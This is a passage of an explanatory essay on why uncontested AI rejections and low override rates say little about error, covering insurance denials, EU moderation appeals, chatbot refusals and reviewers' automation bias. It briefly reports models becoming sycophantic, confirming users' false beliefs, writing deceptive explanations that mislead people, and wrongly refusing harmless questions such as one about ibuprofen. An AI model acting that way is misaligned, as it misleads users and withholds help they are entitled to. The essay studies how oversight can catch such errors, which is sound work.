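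The number of these denials made by AI systems is unknown. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose. It says that such systems often help make coverage decisions with no human involved, but it doesn't count the resulting denials. According to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, about three in four health plans use AI to approve requests, but only 8–12% use it to support denials. The appeal figures are therefore good evidence that people often leave denials unchallenged, but they show little about how people respond to AI.

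### Reasons for not appealing

A patient who doesn't appeal may have rationalized the denial, but surveys show more ordinary reasons for not appealing. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults. About one in five reported that an insurer had denied them or a family member care that a doctor had recommended, and about half of these had appealed. That appeal rate is far higher than three in a thousand, probably because people remember denials that mattered to them, while insurers also count every duplicate claim.

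Fierce Healthcare's *21% of adults experienced a coverage denial in the past year* reports that 56% of those who hadn't appealed a denial were unsure whether they had the right to, and 34% didn't know whom to contact. Others were resigned to the denial because they thought an appeal would make no difference.

Low stakes and lack of time also keep people from objecting. In *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, Gupta (2024) reports that among people who had not challenged a bill they thought their insurance should have covered, 29% said the amount was too small to be worth the trouble and 25% said they didn't have time.

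Fatigue affects people who have already started to object. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, a woman called Sally described being passed from one person to another and waiting days for calls back. Oscar, a man in his thirties, was busy and worried about his credit record, so he paid for laboratory tests that his insurer had refused to cover. He said he hadn't wanted to pay, but the insurer's records would show an unappealed denial and a paid bill.

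None of these people had decided that the denial was right. When the Commonwealth Fund asked everyone who had experienced a denial who was responsible, nearly nine in ten blamed the insurer. Even if none of the others had appealed, they would make up only about a fifth of the people who didn't appeal. It is therefore unlikely that most people kept quiet because they approved of the denial. This doesn't put a firm limit on rationalization, though, because someone can blame her insurer and still believe that the denial followed the rules.

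Researchers could separate these explanations by taking people who hadn't appealed and offering a random half of them a completed appeal that needed only a signature. People held back by ignorance, cost or fatigue should mostly accept. People who had come to agree with the denial should decline, but so might people who still thought appealing was pointless. So the researchers would also need to ask those who declined whether they thought the denial was correct. AI tools that write appeal letters may soon provide a natural version of this experiment. As appealing becomes easier, those who still don't appeal will increasingly be people who agree with the decision or have given up.

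### Posts removed in the European Union

Automation is better documented in content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. The act also lets users complain to the platform for free and then take the dispute to an independent body.

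Users contested 165 million decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, according to Maynard's calculation from their own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. Together, these complaints amount to fewer than two for every hundred decisions in the database, although the platforms' reports and the database don't cover exactly the same platforms and dates.

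Reversal rates ranged from 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN to 9.6% at YouTube. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, review complaints less generously, or receive more baseless complaints. It also suspended about 1.5 million users for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could discourage others from complaining even if they have a good case.

Very few disputes reach an independent body. Users submitted 14,989 in the same half-year, and 85.5% of the 7,770 decided cases went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. Another explanation is procedural. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these independent bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often don't send it the disputed content. It then decides for the user by default, which doesn't show whether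 the removal was wrong.

TikTok's figures show how hard it is to infer an error rate from appeals, even when most decisions are automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and that it put the precision of its automated decisions at 97.6%. At that precision, about 2.5 million automated removals would have been wrong. But Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints. The complaints may also concern accounts, advertisements or decisions by human moderators, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but neither can be substituted for the other.

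A steady number of appeals isn't reassuring either. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* discusses a period when Meta took action against much more content. One might expect appeals to rise if Meta had started to block harmless posts, but the total stayed level. The article recommends also checking how many appeals succeeded. That is a better test, but it still misses the users who never appealed. They may not have approved of the decisions, and few of the Reddit users in Jhaver and colleagues' survey approved of theirs.

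### Who presses thumbs down

Someone whose chatbot refuses a request has less to gain from objecting than someone with a denied claim, because pressing thumbs down won't get them an answer. The users who do press it are probably those with strong feelings or a habit of giving feedback, so their ratings may not reflect what other users think.

Users who leave the service don't rate later refusals, so ratings can improve because the least satisfied people have gone. Suppose a chatbot refuses one request from each of 1,000 users every month. 200 of them hate refusals and press thumbs down 20% of the time, while the other 800 do so 5% of the time. In the first month, 80 refusals get a thumbs down, or 8%. If half of the users who hate refusals then leave, the rate falls to 60 in 900, or 6.7%, although the chatbot refuses just as before.

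A developer could notice users leaving but might not know why. Rationalization might be even harder to detect, because a user who decides that chatbots shouldn't discuss medicines may keep using the service but stop asking about them. She would then get fewer refusals and might become more satisfied with the service.

Developers rarely disclose how they use these ratings. OpenAI did so after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company explained that May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had released the update after favourable tests with users, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

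This case confirms that users' ratings can change a model's behaviour through training. But users mostly dislike refusals, so giving thumbs ratings more weight would more likely produce a model that refuses too little.

In a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be undermining users' judgement, for instance by confirming false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Users rated conversations with these signs more favourably than others. Ratings were lower than usual when users appeared to have acted on the model's judgement instead of their own, which suggests that some regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings.

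The study was mostly about a model that went along with its users, so it is not evidence that people rationalize refusals. It does show that approval can be least reliable when the user doesn't know anything went wrong. The woman is in that position if she wrongly believes her question was dangerous. She might change her mind after talking to a pharmacist, but she is unlikely to go back and rate the refusal.

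### Checking refusals that nobody contested

Satisfaction scores, complaints and appeals don't show how often the system is wrong when nobody objects. A developer can estimate this by having independent experts review a random sample of uncontested refusals and decide what the rules required in each case. Adding the estimated number of wrong uncontested refusals to the number found through complaints gives the total.

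In the earlier example, users who saw the soothing sentence left 935 refusals uncontested, and 270 of those (29%) were wrong. Users of the better system also left 935 uncontested, but only 80 (9%) were wrong. A random sample of 50 uncontested refusals would contain about 14 wrong ones in the first case and four in the second, so even a small audit would usually distinguish two systems with the same complaint rate. A company with many more refusals would need to check about 400 to estimate a rate of 29% to within four or five percentage points.

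Rare mistakes require larger samples. If 1% of uncontested refusals are wrong, an auditor has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer can concentrate on subjects that users can't judge for themselves, such as medicines, provided it chooses cases at random within each subject and adjusts the overall estimate to account for the uneven sampling. Choosing the refusals with the worst ratings would again leave out those that users had accepted.

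The auditors need more than the system's own records. If a bank's system rejects an applicant because it has the wrong income for her, the rejection will look correct to anyone who reads only the file. The auditors would have to contact some applicants and check the facts. A pharmacist could judge whether the ibuprofen question was safe for a chatbot to answer, but would have to read a private conversation. The developer would therefore need the user's consent or a way to conceal her identity. Auditors should also reach their own verdict before they see the explanation the user received, since it might soothe them too.

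Some companies measure accuracy beyond the cases that users appeal. TikTok's precision figure covers its automated decisions in general, and Meta published a precision figure for all removals with its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. These figures are more informative than reversal rates, but outsiders can't easily check who judged the removals or by what standard.

Regulators have some of the necessary powers. KFF reports that California requires periodic assessments of the AI tools insurers use to review care, and that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated decision systems at any time. Neither rule, as KFF describes it, specifically requires a random check of uncontested denials. The automatic independent review in Medicare Advantage doesn't cover these denials either, because a case reaches it only after someone has appealed. Collecting data is not enough. According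 to KFF, the federal government has not yet used the figures on denied claims to oversee insurers.

An audit could also test whether a new rejection message hides mistakes. The company would randomly send each customer the old or new message, as the payments company did, and have experts check a sample of refusals in each group, including those that nobody contested. It could then compare how often people contested wrong refusals under each message. If the new message mainly stopped wrongly refused people from contesting, the company should withdraw it, even if customers preferred it.

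## How human reviewers come to endorse an AI's rejections

Staff who review an AI system's rejections can catch mistakes that the people affected never complain about, but only if they judge cases for themselves. Experiments suggest that reviewers are often biased towards the AI's verdict, and that a well-written reason for a rejection can strengthen this bias.

### What the reviewer has at stake

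Suppose an AI system recommends rejecting a woman's loan application, and a loan officer has to confirm or override it. Like an independent rater, the officer loses nothing if she is refused, so he should be less prone than she is to rationalization or reactance.

The loan officer has other reasons to agree with the AI. If he overrides it and the applicant defaults, he is on record as having approved the loan. If he wrongly confirms the rejection, probably nobody finds out, because the bank never sees the repayments she would have made. The woman with the headache had to think of a reason for the chatbot's refusal, but the officer often gets one with the recommendation and can copy it into the file.

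Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It includes accepting a wrong recommendation and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes it as a mental shortcut in which people defer to automated systems because they assume these are more accurate and consistent than humans. Algorithm appreciation, which means giving extra weight to an algorithm's advice, is different because it is sensible if the algorithm is better.

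A careful loan officer sometimes decides he doesn't know enough and asks the applicant for a payslip. AI advice may make people less likely to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Given how the questions were chosen, the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how useful AI advice usually is. People's failure to say "I don't know" is more worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who feels no doubt has no reason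 to look further.

### Written reasons for turning down innovations

The experiment closest to a reviewer's job took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 submissions under three conditions: with no AI help, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the submission, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale for it.

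Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended a rejection. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of a later version of the study, reports that unaided screeners agreed with the AI 54% of the time, and those who saw its recommendations agreed roughly 75% of the time. The 19% is therefore probably a difference in percentage points.

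In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that screeners who read an AI's rationales were particularly likely to follow its recommendations to reject, which "substantially" increased the number of good submissions they turned down. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for overruling a mistaken recommendation. Wright gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

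According to Okoone, four experts decided which submissions deserved to go forward, and the rationales also led screeners to pass fewer weak submissions. The rationales may therefore have made people stricter without making them worse judges overall. For example, screeners might wrongly reject 10 submissions and wrongly pass 15. If a rationale changed these figures to 18 and 7, many more of the mistakes would harm applicants, but an organization that tracked only overall accuracy would see no change because the total would still be 25.

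In the 2025 version of the study, screeners with AI help outperformed unaided ones whether or not they saw rationales, but in the 2026 version that Wright describes, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving quality. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* is more favourable to the technology. It reports that AI help brought decisions closer to the experts', particularly for novices, but warns that persuasive rationales might lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas with high potential.

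Lane and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. A reviewer could easily mistake consistency for thoroughness. If a model describes a proposal as vague, unoriginal and impractical, it may seem to have found three separate faults, although all three criticisms could come from one negative overall judgment.

The promise of an early-stage idea is also a matter of opinion, and the four experts could have been wrong. A loan officer can check some of the AI's reasons against documents, which might make him harder to persuade, but he might also trust a rationale more because it contains figures.

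### Convincing reasons for false verdicts

An AI system can write a fluent defence of a mistake. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how such defences affect people's judgement. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. To produce deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because…" about true statements.

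A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true news headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding an explanation lowered belief in the true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in the false ones by a further 0.32. Calling a true headline false had the larger effect, and it more closely resembles a wrong rejection.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far people's ratings could move. Someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more convinced when an AI agrees with her, but she can become much less convinced when it disagrees.

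People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. But explanations whose logic didn't support the verdict were less convincing, so participants were paying some attention to the content. This is evidence that people don't accept just anything phrased as a reason. It also suggests that the most dangerous rationale for a reviewer is a valid argument from a false premise. For example, "Her income is too low for this loan" is a good reason to reject an applicant only if the income on file is correct.

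*Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) describes MIT research which found that people can make worse decisions with AI when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. For example, a loan officer who reads the same file as the AI would make this mistake if he took their agreement as confirmation.

### Leaving a hard choice to the AI

Reviewers may also want to believe that the AI is good at its job, because this makes them more comfortable approving its decisions. Hüholt's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports two experiments on this motive. Participants chose between two real charities. One would use a $5 donation to give a child a mosquito net, and the other would use $7 to give seven children vitamin A supplements. Participants could instead leave the decision to an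 AI or to another person, depending on their group.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% of those offered an AI delegated the decision to it, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. People who delegated felt less responsible for the outcome, particularly if they had delegated to an AI.

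The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real. When it was real rather than imaginary, more people delegated to the AI (29.7% against 25.9%) but fewer to a person (15.9% against 20.7%). People also rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly if they could delegate to it, especially when the donation was real. Real money doesn't make an AI more competent, so Hüholt concludes that participants raised their opinion of it to justify handing over the choice.

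This is the best evidence of rationalization among people who decide for others, but it has another possible explanation. Participants could reasonably have assumed that researchers who let an AI direct real donations had grounds to trust it. The reasons participants gave in the first experiment don't show which explanation is right. Based on the percentages, about 13 people said they delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility, and about 12 said the same of delegating to a person. About 30 said they expected a better decision from the AI, while only one said so of the person. They may have believed this, or found it a more respectable reason to give.

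The participants also delegated before the AI had decided anything, whereas a reviewer sees the AI's decision first. But a loan officer who dislikes turning people down can still delegate in effect by accepting whatever the AI recommends. If he tells himself that it assesses risk better than he does, he can feel that he has acted responsibly.

### Explanations that people leave unopened

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the reviewer reads it. In two further experiments, with 393 and 492 people, Hüholt showed participants an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma or a similar case involving only damage to property. They could then view an explanation without paying or spending extra time. Most did, about as often in the moral cases as in the property cases.

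However, people who wanted to be accurate were more likely to open the explanation, and people who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to. Hüholt reports tentative evidence that this second group avoided explanations mainly when the AI had disagreed with them. In the second of these experiments, people were also less likely to open an explanation if the AI had agreed with them. This could weaken oversight, because a reviewer who shares the AI's initial assessment of an applicant may never see the faulty reasoning behind it.

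People avoided explanations more often when they had money at stake. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

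Some participants earned more if the borrower repaid the loan. They were more eager than others to see the scores but more likely to avoid the explanations, particularly if they knew that these might involve race or gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so participants were apparently avoiding learning that a profitable decision might be discriminatory, rather than avoiding the reading itself.

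Chan's second experiment shows how a reviewer could miss a mistake without any such motive. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably wrong if it was based on the gap. But participants offered 25.6% less than before. Their offers rose only when the researchers walked them through the logic, in which case they increased by 23.7%. A loan officer who has information about an applicant that the AI lacks may similarly fail to see that he should check what the AI's label was based on.

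### When reviewers catch mistakes, and when they overdo it

Explanations sometimes make people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. In one of the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's suggestions. Those who saw a partial explanation, which left them some of the thinking to do, relied less on wrong suggestions than those who saw none. Full explanations reduced this reliance further. But people can usually check a point of grammar once someone points it out, and it is much harder to check a prediction that an applicant will default or that an invention will fail.

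*When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that, in a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, people recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% of the time when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The first version of the study's paper called this a "persuasion paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the phrase, reported that differences between the four kinds of support tested were not statistically significant (p = .055), and concluded that no single kind works best for every task. SmarterArticles takes the evidence to mean that explanations reliably raise confidence, but that whether they improve decisions depends on whether the reader can check them.

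Marcoccia and colleagues found that people sought and followed wrong AI advice less when they gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, although they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that people rely less on mistaken AI advice when checking an explanation is easier or brings a greater benefit.

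Paying reviewers to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as the AI improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. One reason is that reviewers have to check more cases to find each mistake. If checking a case takes $2 worth of effort and one rejection in 10 is wrong, a reviewer needs a bonus of at least $20 per mistake found to make checking worthwhile. If one in 100 is wrong, he needs at least $200. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, adds that reviewers lose first-hand command of the work as AI takes over more of it, which makes them less able to recognize mistakes.

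Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override an AI too readily. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of information relevant to the task. They suspected the AI of bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A bank that saw overrides rise after it introduced explanations might mistake its staff's suspicion for more careful review.

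### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. These include many of the systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules generally wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that refuses to discuss ibuprofen.

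Under the original act, most of these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular bank therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

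Article 14 doesn't set a rate at which reviewers should override a system, and a fixed rate would make little sense, since the right one depends on how often the system is wrong. But awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. A loan officer can understand the bias well and still have a queue of cases, a persuasive rationale for each and no reward for disagreeing.

### Why a low override rate proves little

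A low override rate doesn't show that an organization's AI is accurate, because reviewers are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before making up their minds. At MIT Solve, screeners who never saw the AI's recommendations disagreed with them 46% of the time, while those who saw them disagreed about 25% of the time, even though the recommendations were no better. So if reviewers reverse only 4% of an AI's rejections, it doesn't follow that the other 96% are sound.

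Like a complaint rate, an override rate depends on three unknowns. Let e be the share of rejections that are wrong, c the share of wrong rejections that reviewers override, and f the share of correct rejections that they override by mistake. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The table gives three invented examples, each with 1,000 rejections.

| Situation | Wrong rejections | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate |
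|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, attentive reviewers | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4% |
| Inaccurate AI, deferential reviewers | 300 | 30 | 10 | 4% |
| Accurate AI, suspicious reviewers | 25 | 20 | 180 | 20% |

The first two organizations would report the same override rate, although reviewers let five wrong rejections stand in one and 270 in the other. The third organization's problem is that its reviewers reverse so many correct decisions, which would make its AI appear to be the worst of the three.

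Okoone suggests testing whether reviewers notice planted or already known errors. If the organization also includes rejections that it knows to be right, as in the similar test for raters, it can estimate c and f and then work out the error rate:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

For the deferential reviewers in the table, c is 10% and f is about 1.4%, which gives the correct error rate of 30%. But when reviewers override so rarely, a small error in c changes the estimate a lot. If the test had put c at 8%, the formula would have given 39%. The planted cases also need to be about as hard as real ones, because reviewers would catch more of the easy ones and the formula would then underestimate the AI's error rate. A random audit by independent experts avoids these problems but takes more of the experts' time.

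Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's, as Okoone recommends. This would show how often reviewers and the AI disagree when neither has influenced the other, though not which is right. It would take time, and saving time is a major reason for using AI. MIT Solve, which received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, says its tool halved screening time. An organization could keep most of that saving by asking for an independent verdict on a random tenth of cases, provided reviewers could not tell in advance which ones it would compare with the AI's.
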